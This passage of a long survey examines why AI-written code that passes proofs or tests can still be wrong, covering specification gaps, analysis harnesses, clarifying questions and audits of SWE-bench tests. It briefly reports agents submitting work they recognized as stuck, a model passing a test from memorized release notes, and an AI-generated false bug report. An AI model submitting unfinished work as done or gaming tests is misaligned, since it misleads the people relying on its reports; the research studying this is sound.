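Their own system requires a postcondition that refers to a separate specification, but 11% of its verified programs on one set of tasks and 15% on another still failed hidden tests. If the tests and tools were correct, the most likely explanation is that the specifications did not match the requests.

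Preconditions can also have the opposite problem and cover too little. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified code, a model wrote that a number k must be less than the number of distinct values in a list, although k may also equal it. Even a correct proof under this precondition gives no assurance about the case where they are equal, which users are allowed to submit, just as the earlier bound gives none about the missing 2% of real use.

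### An input range that hides a bug

The same thing can happen when a model prepares code for an analyser. Static analysers examine a program without running it and warn of possible errors, but many of their warnings are false alarms. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a language model to help separate the real errors from the false alarms. The model writes a *harness*, a small program that sets up just enough of the surrounding software for a more precise analyser to examine the suspicious code. If this analyser rules out the error, the error is impossible in the harness, but whether it is also impossible in the original program depends on what the model put into the harness.

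The main example is a real bug in an Android audio driver. The driver receives a number from the user, rejects anything above 16, and uses the number as the limit of a loop that fills a list with room for 16 items. An attacker can bypass the check because the number arrives as a 64-bit integer and the driver then stores it in 32 bits. The number −4,294,967,279 passes the check because it is below 16, but shortening it to 32 bits turns it into 17, so the loop writes past the end of the list.

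In normal use the number lies between 0 and 16, so a model could plausibly write that range into the harness. The analyser would then correctly find no error in the harness, so the developers would dismiss a warning about a real bug. Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a recorded run.

The researchers measured this problem on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which concerned real bugs. When GPT-5.5 could choose the input values itself, the analysis dismissed nine real bugs, eight of them because the model had chosen too narrow a range. Their system, EVIDENT, instead tells the model to let each relevant number take any value its type allows. This change alone reduced the number of real bugs dismissed from nine to one.

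EVIDENT also checks the harness in three ways:

- It compares the range of each input at the start with its range when the driver's own code begins, in case the harness has narrowed it in between.
- It confirms that the analyser reached the suspicious operation, since an analysis that breaks off early finds no error there either.
- It looks for skipped steps along the path that the original warning described.

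If a check fails, the model can try to repair the harness, and the warning stays open if the repairs do not work. With these checks, EVIDENT kept all 40 real bugs. It dismissed 102 of the 160 false alarms instead of 116, which left developers 14 more to read.

Forty bugs are a small sample, and 39 of them came from a single detector. Even if the sample were random, the 3/n rule would only put the share of lost bugs below about 7.5%. Li and colleagues also developed the checks on these same 200 warnings, although with a different model. The checks do not prove that a harness is faithful, and they do not cover restrictions that link several inputs, such as requiring one to be smaller than another.

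### What a model may assume about code it cannot see

An LLM given one function from a large program has to make assumptions about the rest. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* that the LLM's conclusions are right or wrong only relative to a *completion model*, the set of possible versions of the missing code that one is willing to consider.

In their example, a function saves the location of a record's list of numbers, sets the whole record to zero, and then returns the first number at the saved location. It always returns zero if the record contains the numbers themselves, but not if the record contains only the address of numbers stored elsewhere, because those numbers are unchanged. The excerpt doesn't include the record's definition, so it is defensible to say either that the function always returns zero or that it doesn't.

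They also discuss an AI-generated report of a security flaw in cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. According to the report, a copying instruction could overflow, although the code checks the length just before copying. The overflow is possible if a function omitted from the excerpt can return a false length. The real function returns the correct length, as most programmers would have assumed.

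A bug is possible if even one acceptable completion of the missing code triggers it, so a proof that there is no bug has to cover every acceptable completion. If everything that compiles is acceptable, almost nothing is provable, because the missing code could do anything. Accepting only well-behaved code makes proofs possible, but then somebody has to check that the real code meets that restriction.

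Models do not always make that check. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) asked an agent whether two pieces of code were equivalent. One called a function named "has_value" and the other called "IsEmpty". The agent assumed from common naming conventions that the functions were exact opposites, and it kept reasoning incorrectly even when it had both definitions. The researchers then translated the agent's explanations into logical statements and checked those by machine, which caught six of its eight wrong judgments across 20 such questions. The agent used Gemini models that are now several generations old, so the error rate is out of date, but the checking method does not depend on the model.

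### Bugs in verified systems

Human-written proofs have the same weak point. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems that coordinate several servers. Each had a machine-checked proof. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
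| Verified protocols | 0 | |
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries installed, a tool could accept incorrect programs |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification did not guarantee that each request takes effect only once |

One of the shim bugs arose because the proof assumed a reliable network, in which no message arrives twice. The servers sent each other updates by a method that can deliver duplicates, and they applied an update each time it arrived. Suppose a client sets a value to "NA" and then changes it to "Request", and another client answers with "Reply". If the "NA" update then arrives again, a third client can see the reply but not the request.

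Three prototypes are a small sample, but the absence of protocol bugs is impressive. Fonseca and colleagues also examined known bugs in mature unverified systems, and many of those were in the protocols. The proofs had worked where they applied, and the remaining bugs were at the limits of what the proofs covered.

The Lean version of zlib gave a similar result in April 2026. For *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a researcher had Claude attack the library without telling it the code was verified. In 105 million fuzzing runs, Claude found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it did find a crash in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified.

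It also found a serious memory error in Lean's runtime, the unverified code on which every Lean program runs. The error was an integer overflow, like Bentley's. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n. If n was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the program reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read far more data into them.

### Whether stated assumptions get checked

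Advocates of proof can reply that people can at least read and check a stated assumption. The one-gigabyte limit appears in the zlib theorem, whereas Ariane's assumption about velocity was missing from the source code. A tool can reject the line of code that sets a range of 0 to 16 in a harness. By contrast, when GPT-5.5 judged the warnings itself and gave its reasons in prose, it dismissed between 11 and 18 of the 40 real bugs, depending on the set-up.

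Proofs also narrow down where to test. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in components that typically had only a few hundred lines, and a toolkit that tests just those components can detect 13 of them.

This reply is convincing for assumptions that someone has written down and someone else examines. The zlib theorem did not mention the runtime, so reading it more carefully would not have exposed that error. Bentley's book did state that the program sets the midpoint to the average of the two positions, but readers missed the assumption behind that sentence for twenty years.

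As proofs become easier to produce, more depends on the people who write and read specifications. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a developer at Anthropic who had Claude formalize some of the company's code and got 16 proposed fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not yet show that the code is correct, because the proof covers only the model and specification that the AI wrote.

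Kleppmann agrees that the difficulty will move to the specification, and suggests that AI could translate between formal and ordinary language for people who cannot read proofs. Kleppmann considers the risk that some meaning will be lost in translation manageable, but the record so far is less reassuring. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark that pairs programming tasks with formal specifications in Lean, and found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted.

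## The view that unstated requirements should be brought into the open

A specification can be wrong because the request behind it was incomplete. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a program that receives two whole numbers, A and B, and must output "the square of A + B". For 2 and 3, the answer is 25 if the square applies to the sum and 7 if it applies only to A. Neither a test nor a proof can settle which reading the user meant.

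When people develop software in stages, they turn requirements into a design and the design into code, and at each stage somebody may notice an open question. Wu argues that a language model collapses these stages into one, so it settles every open question without flagging any of them. Wu cites the computer scientist Mary Shaw, who objects that "vibe coding" (describing a program to a model and using what comes back) skips the shift from the language of the world to the language of the machine, which is also where Jackson's lift failed.

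The usual benchmarks do little to discourage this. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) points out that they use concise, well-defined requirements, so a model rarely needs to ask anything. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) add that an agent scores the same whether it guesses a missing requirement correctly or asks about it.

A model can bring unstated requirements into the open by asking the user before it writes the code, or by writing the code and then reporting what it assumed. Asking takes up the user's time at the start, on questions that may not matter. A report covers only choices the model made, but someone has to read it, and changing a choice means changing finished code.

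### How AssumptionMiner lists assumptions

Wu's system, AssumptionMiner, reports assumptions in three steps. First, it gives a model the request and the generated code and prompts it to list every design decision the request does not require, with at least one realistic alternative for each. Each entry also has a category, a reason, a confidence score and a severity.

Second, the system links each entry to lines of code. It splits the program into parts such as function calls and assignments, selects the kinds of parts that suit the entry's category, searches them for words from the entry, and narrows the matches to a small region.

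Third, the user can change an entry. The system then sends the model the new decision, the linked lines and five lines of context on either side, and puts the rewritten lines back into the program. In Wu's main example, a login system protects stored passwords with MD5, a method that is no longer secure. The user picks bcrypt, a stronger one, and the model rewrites only the password function.

To evaluate the system, Wu built a benchmark of 180 tasks with 676 assumptions:

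| Category | Example of an open question | Share of tasks | Assumptions | F1 score of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Can the list be empty? | 86% | 203 | 0.71 |
| Error policy | Report an error or return an empty list? | 81% | 166 | 0.77 |
| Performance | Use more memory to save time? | 76% | 151 | 0.85 |
| Data format | Return positions or numbers? | 75% | 143 | 0.80 |
| Persistence | Keep data in memory or in a database? | 4% | 8 | 0.67 |
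| Security | How should passwords be stored? | 3% | 5 | 0.50 |

That is an average of 3.8 assumptions per task. But Wu used deliberately ambiguous requests, so this is no estimate for ordinary ones.

The last column is for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model anyone can download. An *F1 score* combines two measures, and the security row is small enough to calculate by hand. The model listed seven security assumptions, and three of them matched the five in the reference list. Its *precision*, the share of its entries that were right, was 3/7. Its *recall*, the share of the reference assumptions that it found, was 3/5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

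F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 3 / (7 + 5) = 0.5.

A model that listed every assumption it could think of would have high recall but low precision, and so a low F1.

Two open models together scored 0.816 on the whole benchmark, where an entry counted as correct if the reference list had any entry of the same category for that task. When the entry also had to name the same decision, the score fell to 0.66. At that level, the system misses about a third of the reference decisions, and about a third of its own entries match nothing in the reference list. This stricter score is approximate, because the software that compared the descriptions matched human judgment on only 24 of 30 sample pairs.

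Some of the misses occur because Wu's method of combining the two models keeps at most one entry per category for each task. In the two-number program, "there is only one pair" and "return an empty list if there is none" both belong to the error policy category, so the combined system cannot report both.

GPT-4o wrote the reference list. Wu and a second developer checked 111 of its entries and rejected two, but nobody checked the other 567. The two developers also judged only entries already on the list, so the scores don't reflect assumptions GPT-4o overlooked.

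### What happened when an assumption changed

The links between assumptions and code were less accurate than the lists. On the 109 entries that people had verified, the system chose roughly the right lines 57% of the time, or 64% when a model did the linking.

Wu then changed one assumption in each of the 180 programs and compared four ways of updating the code. The middle column shows how many single-character edits separate the old and new versions, as a share of the longer one:

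| Method | Size of the change | Programs that still compile |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the request by hand and start again | 57% | 100% |
| Generate the program again with the new decision | 55% | 100% |
| Give a model the whole program and ask for the change | 31% | 100% |
| AssumptionMiner | 24% | 83% |

AssumptionMiner made the smallest changes but broke one program in six. Most failures were cascading edits, in which changing one decision invalidates code that belongs to another decision. In the login system, for example, the code that handles a wrong password was written for MD5 and was no longer valid after the switch to bcrypt.

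Compiling is also a weak test, and Wu did not check whether the revised programs did what the new decision required. On these results, most developers would do better to give a model the whole program, since this changed only slightly more text and the revised program compiled every time. The list of assumptions is therefore more useful than the targeted rewriting. Wu did not study any users, so it is still unknown whether developers make better decisions with such a list.

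### Whether models notice that something is missing

ClarifyGPT, an earlier system that Mu and colleagues published in 2024, has a model write several programs for the same request and checks whether they behave alike. If they don't, the request is probably ambiguous, and the system asks the user about the difference. For the two-number task, one program might return the numbers' positions and another the numbers themselves. But if all the programs make the same assumption, this check won't detect it.

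HumanEvalComm, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and Fard, tested whether models ask questions when a task description is inconsistent, ambiguous or incomplete. The models usually wrote code instead.

Later studies gave agents real software projects. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 problem reports from SWE-bench and had GPT-4o write a vaguer summary of each. Agents received either the full report or the summary, and ideally would ask questions only when given the summary. Without explicit encouragement, they almost never asked. When told it could ask about anything unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly whether to ask 74% of the time but failed to ask about 44% of the summaries. When told that asking was critical to success, it chose correctly 89% of the time. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any instructions.

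More recent models still miss many gaps. Trinh and colleagues built 300 tasks, each with three to five pieces of information missing, ambiguous or contradictory. When given all the information, four models from early 2026 solved 67% to 85% of the software engineering tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask questions, they solved only 1% to 9%.

This drop overstates the underlying weakness, because an agent can pass only if it resolves every gap. The models found 24% to 36% of the gaps in these tasks. If an agent finds each gap independently with probability 0.36, then by Dijkstra's p^N formula it finds all four in a task with probability 0.36^4, or about 1.7%.

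A model that notices a gap does not always ask about it either. In 45% of the cases that the researchers classed as alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

How often a model asks questions also depends on the software around it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four agent programs, which connect a model to its tools and decide what information it sees. On tasks with unclear or missing information, agents asked a question in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with three of the programs, but in 26.6% with the fourth. Developers may therefore be able to get more questions without training a new model.

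One weakness of these benchmarks is that researchers create the gaps artificially. *ClarEval* (2026) instructs a model to rewrite clear exercises so that nobody can solve them without asking questions. But deleting information does not always leave a real gap. In one failure that Fang and colleagues describe, they removed an example showing that ABC should become ABCBA, the shortest palindrome that starts with ABC, and the model produced ABCCBA. The request still asked for a shortest palindrome, so the model failed by misreading the request, not because information was missing.

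### How much the answers help

The largest improvements come from projects where the client knows things the agent cannot find out alone. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client for as long as it likes, and then has to build the software without further help. For two of the models, the researchers also measured success without questions and with complete requirements from the start:

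| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking closed between half and two-thirds of the gap. The first column is so low partly because the tests require a specific way of starting the program and a specific output format, which an agent can hardly guess. The agents also had instructions to ask about such details, so the results measure how much asking helps, not how often agents think to ask. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the tasks after asking.

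The agents sometimes misunderstood the client's answers. When the researchers separately quizzed each agent on what the client wanted, it got 3% to 6% of the requirements wrong, depending on the model, even though the client had fully explained them.

Asking questions helps less when the agent can work out the missing information. *LHAW* (2026) removed information from tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench. GPT-5.2 gained 22 percentage points from asking and reached 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 79% without asking and gained nothing from being able to ask.

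### The objection that users would face too many questions

A complete list of assumptions would be long for a large program. Wu's two developers each spent about four hours on 111 entries, or roughly two minutes per entry. The benchmark has 676 assumptions in about 1,900 lines of code. At that rate, a thousand-line program would have around 350, and reviewing them would take about 12 hours. This is probably an overestimate, since the requests were deliberately ambiguous and the developers also checked categories and line numbers. But *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) mentions a developer whose weekly output had grown to between 10,000 and 20,000 lines with coding agents, and nobody could review a full list of assumptions for that much code.

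In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep pace with code from agents.

Defenders reply that agents should ask fewer and better questions. One way to encourage this is to penalize irrelevant questions, as Trinh and colleagues do by scoring agents on the F1 of their questions. This score combines precision, the share of questions that address a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps resolved. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, for an F1 of 14.5%.

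Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small model to ask only questions that were likely to matter and that users could probably answer. They then measured how many of 250 incomplete problem reports a separate agent could resolve with the answers:

| Who asked | Questions per report | Reports resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
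| The trained model | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

The trained model led GPT-5 by only three reports, which could easily be chance, but it needed about 40% fewer questions. Agents can also avoid some questions by reading the code first. In the Ambig-SWE experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 did this and asked an average of four questions per problem. Qwen 3 Coder, which asked immediately when the instructions required it to ask, needed six to get about the same amount of information.

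A short list of assumptions could also fit into developers' existing workflows. In the survey, 63% compared an agent's output with the requirements, but this check cannot reveal choices the requirements leave open. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) relied on the agent's closing summary of its changes and the reasons for them. Adding the three or four riskiest assumptions to such a summary would take little effort, provided the model can identify them.

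### The objection that users do not know the answers

In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, an operator with no formal training in software engineering used a coding agent to build a healthcare platform that he or she could not have written alone. If asked how the system should store login sessions, such a user would probably guess or approve whatever the agent suggested. Either answer would make an assumption look like a confirmed requirement.

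Bad questions can cancel out most of the benefit of asking. *Asking What Matters* counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer. When the researchers trained a model without rewarding answerable questions, the agent resolved only 24.4% of the reports, barely more than with no questions.

The usual reply is that the system should ask about things the user can see. The researchers found that users can be expected to answer "Which Python version?" but not a question about the order in which hidden parts of the software run. Examples work well for this. TiCoder, another system Wu describes, generates tests and asks the user to confirm or reject them. For the two-number program, someone who knows nothing about algorithms can still say whether the list 1, 4, 6, 9 should give 1 and 9, 4 and 6, or either.

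This works for questions about what the program should do, but less well for facts about the future. A clinic can say whether it double-books patients, but it may not know how many bookings it will have in three years. An agent can at least record its guess, so that someone can check it when the clinic grows.

There is little evidence yet on how well real users would answer clarifying questions. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) explicitly assumes that users answer correctly. In *SWE-Clar*, a model with access to the complete requirements plays the client, and a second model checks its replies before the agent sees them. A real client may be busy, mistaken or undecided, so the improvements in these experiments are probably larger than most users would get.

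### The objection that models miss their own assumptions

A model can neither ask about nor report an assumption that it has not noticed. The clearest evidence comes from *AM-Bench*, where the researchers removed different kinds of information from the same 48 tasks. Without a clear goal, agents often got stuck, which gave them a reason to ask. Without the rules on what they were allowed to do, they had no such reason:

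| Information | Task finished | Rules followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% |

The agents could not knowingly follow rules they had never seen, and the researchers had included tools that would break those rules, so the 4.7% figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice. The more important result is that the agents seldom asked questions. Huang and colleagues estimate that if every question the agents asked had restored the complete information, the share of fully successful runs would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the rules were missing.

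Some kinds of gap are also harder to notice than others. In one *ClarifyCodeBench* evaluation of five models, none asked about missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie, in more than 12.5% of cases. A missing rule for choosing between two matching pairs is a similar gap. Extended reasoning did not help Claude Sonnet 4.5, which asked 0.29 questions per task without it and 0.24 with it.

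Using a second model to look for assumptions hardly helped in Wu's experiments. Under the strict scoring, the better of the two open models scored 0.654 alone, and the combination scored 0.662. The limit of one entry per category may be part of the reason.

Letting agents ask while they work is more promising. On the database tasks in HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and related documents, but 11% from the task description alone. An agent that has to ask all its questions before starting will therefore miss many gaps.

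Training can also help models ask about missing requirements. Trinh and colleagues gave an open model 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and added a reward for the share of gaps it found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software engineering tasks, and vice versa, so it had learned more than a list of typical database gaps. But people had planted and labelled every gap in the training tasks, and it is unclear how well the skill carries over to assumptions that nobody has thought of.

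## How much incorrect code passes its tests

The four views disagree partly about how often code that passes its tests is wrong on inputs the tests left out. EvalPlus (Liu, Xia, Wang and Zhang, 2023) was an early attempt to measure this. It added tests to HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises that developers then commonly used to compare models. A language model wrote extra inputs for each exercise, and a program varied them without changing their type, so a list of numbers stayed a list of numbers. A reference solution supplied the right answers. With 80 times as many tests, scores fell by up to 28.9%, depending on the model and how many attempts it had.

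Those exercises need only a few lines of code, and current models solve them easily. Later studies mostly use SWE-bench, where agents must change large existing programs.

### Tests that the benchmark does not run

In each SWE-bench task, the agent receives a problem report from an open-source project and the code from before the developers fixed the problem. The agent submits a *patch*, a proposed change to the code, without seeing the tests. The benchmark then runs the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix. The patch should make the tests that failed before the fix pass, without breaking those that already passed. Most of the studies below use SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks that remained after 93 developers screened the original collection for faulty ones.

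Projects usually have many test files besides those selected to check a patch. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of these other files on 877 passing patches from three agents. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed tests that the developers' fix passed. One was supposed to make the web framework Django encode users' session data in an older format, but a test in another file showed that Django's existing decoder could not read the result.

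This 7.8% mainly measures a shortcut in the benchmark. A project that runs its whole test suite before accepting a change would have caught all 68 patches. Counting the wrong patches that pass every test a project has is harder, because it requires new tests.

### New tests for old tasks

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write such tests and ran them on both the developers' fix and the agents' patches. This is differential testing with the developers' fix as the oracle. Whenever the results differed, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests had been too weak.

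In one task, the charting library seaborn had to fit a curve through a set of points even if some values were missing. The original test had values missing from x and y together. One agent's patch removes the missing values from x and y separately, then reports an error if the two lists have different lengths. Suppose the x values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the y values are 10, 20, 30, 40:

| Missing values | x after removal | y after removal | Result |
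|---|---|---|---|
| Second x and second y | 1, 3, 4 | 10, 30, 40 | Correct |
| Second x only | 1, 3, 4 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | Error |
| Second x and third y | 1, 3, 4 | 10, 20, 40 | No error, but 3 is paired with 20 |

The new test covers the case in the middle row. The case in the last row is worse for users because the program would draw a plausible curve through a point that is not in the data.

UTBoost found 36 tasks with weak tests across SWE-bench Verified and a smaller collection, SWE-bench Lite. It also found 345 wrong patches that the benchmarks had counted as correct, some because the tests were weak and others because the benchmarks' software misread the logs that record which tests passed. On SWE-bench Verified, the new tests exposed 92 wrong patches and a better log reader exposed 79.

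### How SWE-ABS builds stronger tests

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. Its stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

SWE-ABS first gives GPT-5 the problem report and the developers' fix and tests, and asks it for further tests of unusual cases. The model then loosens any test that requires an incidental detail of the fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, SWE-ABS analyzes the code to find the lines that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and the model writes tests for any of these lines that no test has run.

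SWE-ABS then uses a form of mutation testing in which a model writes subtly wrong patches that pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each patch behaves differently from the developers' fix. If a wrong patch also passes the new tests, the model writes another test to reject it. If a patch is equivalent to the fix but fails, the model loosens the test that rejected it.

The initial tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Covering the missed lines raised that number only to 198, while adding the invented faults raised it to 251. These results support the earlier point that running every line is an unreliable criterion.

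The researchers' main example is a Django task about passing a database password to another program through an environment variable, a named setting that a program receives from the operating system when it starts. Environment variables can hold only text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first, but 25 of the agents' patches pass it on unchanged. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so all 25 patches passed. SWE-ABS added a test with the number 123456 as the password, and all 25 patches failed.

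SWE-ABS cost about $2.50 and took 18.5 minutes per task. This gives some support to the view that better tests are enough, because a model found these errors cheaply without a proof or questions to the user. But SWE-ABS depends on the developers' fix at nearly every step, and new software has no such fix.

### Wrong or merely different

A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix may still be a good solution, but some rejected patches are wrong under any interpretation of the task. One patch to Sphinx, a tool that generates documentation, printed the Python expression `A[()]` as `A[]`, which is not valid Python. In another task, Django was supposed to show a "Save as new" button to users with permission to add records, instead of those with permission to change them. The patch required both permissions, so it hid the button from users who could add records but not change them.

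The password example is less clear. The task was to rewrite the way Django starts the other program, and Yu, Cao and colleagues' summary of the request does not mention non-text passwords. The conversion in the developers' fix suggests that they wanted to allow them. Even so, an agent that expected every password to be text assumed what many programmers would.

Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that the tests for 53 tasks still required details specific to the developers' fix. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display certain data. The developers' fix happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and the new test required that limit although the bug report didn't mention it. The researchers corrected these tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the number to 1,683, or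 15%, so nearly a quarter of the rejections depend on tests that the researchers had to correct.

The researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error. They classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, and the rest fell into smaller categories. They had no category for patches that were correct or impossible to judge, so this exercise could not show how many rejections were mistaken.

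Besides running the existing tests, Wang and colleagues had a small model write tests on which the agent's patch and the developers' fix would give different results. It succeeded for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. They inspected 77 of these and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, because correctness depended on details that the problem report left open.

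One undecided patch concerned Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, which crashed when saving certain figures. The patch stopped the crash, but the figure had no drawing surface after it was loaded again, whereas the developers' fix kept the surface. The person who reported the crash asked only for it to stop, so the choice of whether to keep the surface is an implicit assumption in Wu's sense.

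The estimated error rate is about 11%. This estimate scales the 22 certain errors up to all 260 patches and adds 23 wrong patches that only the existing tests had caught. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the rate would be about 31%. Most of the gap between these two rates comes from incomplete requests, so more tests alone cannot narrow it.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The studies measured different things:

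| Tests | Patches examined | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The projects' own full test suites | 877 from three agents | 7.8% |
| UTBoost, only on the 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that it found to have weak tests | 584 from many agents | 15.7% |
| UTBoost, on all 500 tasks | 11,041 from the top 30 agents | 1.0% |
| SWE-ABS, on all 500 tasks | The same 11,041 | 19.8% |

The two bottom rows are the most informative because they cover the same patches, so the rise from 1.0% to 19.8% is due entirely to the different tests. If the rejections are correct, each figure is a minimum that depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked for errors. An average of the four figures would not be meaningful because it would mix different sets of patches and different tests.

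The large number of patches also makes the figures look more precise than they are. The 11,041 patches come from only 500 tasks, about 22 for each, and one missing test can let through a group of them, as the 25 password patches show. A fair estimate of the uncertainty would treat the tasks as the sample. The tasks come from 12 Python projects, with almost half from Django.

### Errors of stronger models

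One might expect the problem to fade as models improve, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer to hide. Yu, Cao and colleagues also tested 29 models in the same simple agent program, so their results can be compared. The last two columns here are calculated from the scores:

| Model | Original score | Score with stronger tests | Passing patches rejected | Failures the original tests missed |
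|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.8% | 45.8% | 29% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 71.8% | 56.8% | 21% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% | 39% |

GPT-4o failed 83.2% of the tasks under the stronger tests. The original tests had missed 6.4 percentage points of that, or 8% of its failures. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 42% of the tasks under the stronger tests, and the original tests had missed 16.4 points of that, or 39% of its failures.

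The stronger models solve far more tasks, but the original tests are much less likely to catch their failures. This is plausible because a weak model often submits code that does not work at all, which any test detects, while a strong model usually gets the ordinary cases right and fails on untested ones. The calculation assumes the stronger tests are correct, so it probably overstates the number of missed failures. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better on unusual inputs.

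### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also contain assumptions and reject code that meets the request. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create, partly for this reason. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

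In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a specific implementation. In one task, an agent had to modify a tool that draws diagrams of programs so that the diagrams showed variable types. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which was not named in the problem description, so a patch that solved the problem with a different function name failed immediately.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. In one case, the developers of SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, had fixed three problems in one function with a single change. The task described only one of the problems, but the tests covered all three. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an overview of such audits, cites a study that found this kind of mismatch between the description and the developers' change in 13.6% of SWE-bench Verified.

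OpenAI chose tasks that its model had trouble with, so 59.4% is a poor estimate of the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark. But the roughly 82 faulty tasks it found make up at least 16% of all 500, more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen some of the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not require, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from Django's release notes. Passing that test is much stronger evidence that the model remembers Django than that it can work out what a user wants.

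OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after another audit, which its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. Engineers judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 tasks to be broken, and a review by AI agents under human supervision found 200. Some tests were too strict and others too weak. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents' review put the figure at 4.1%.

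SWE-ABS, by contrast, exposed at least one wrong patch in 97 of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks (65%). Two differences in method explain much of this gap. OpenAI's reviewers looked closely only at 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, and they looked for faults serious enough to make a task unusable. SWE-ABS counted a task if a patch from any of 13 agents failed a new test.

A test can reject correct code and accept incorrect code at the same time. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task from Flipt, a program that developers use to switch features on and off. One of Flipt's rules checks that a value is *not* in a list. The value 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the rule should return "true". But the benchmark's test requires "false" because it was copied from a version of Flipt with a bug, so only incorrect patches pass.

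In May 2026, the company Datacurve used a language model to judge whether agents had solved a sample of SWE-Bench Pro tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, the benchmark's tests gave the wrong verdict in about a third of the trials. They rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of incorrect ones. Datacurve was promoting a competing benchmark and relied on a model's judgment, so these figures need confirmation. They suggest that rejecting correct code is at least as serious a problem on this benchmark as accepting incorrect code.

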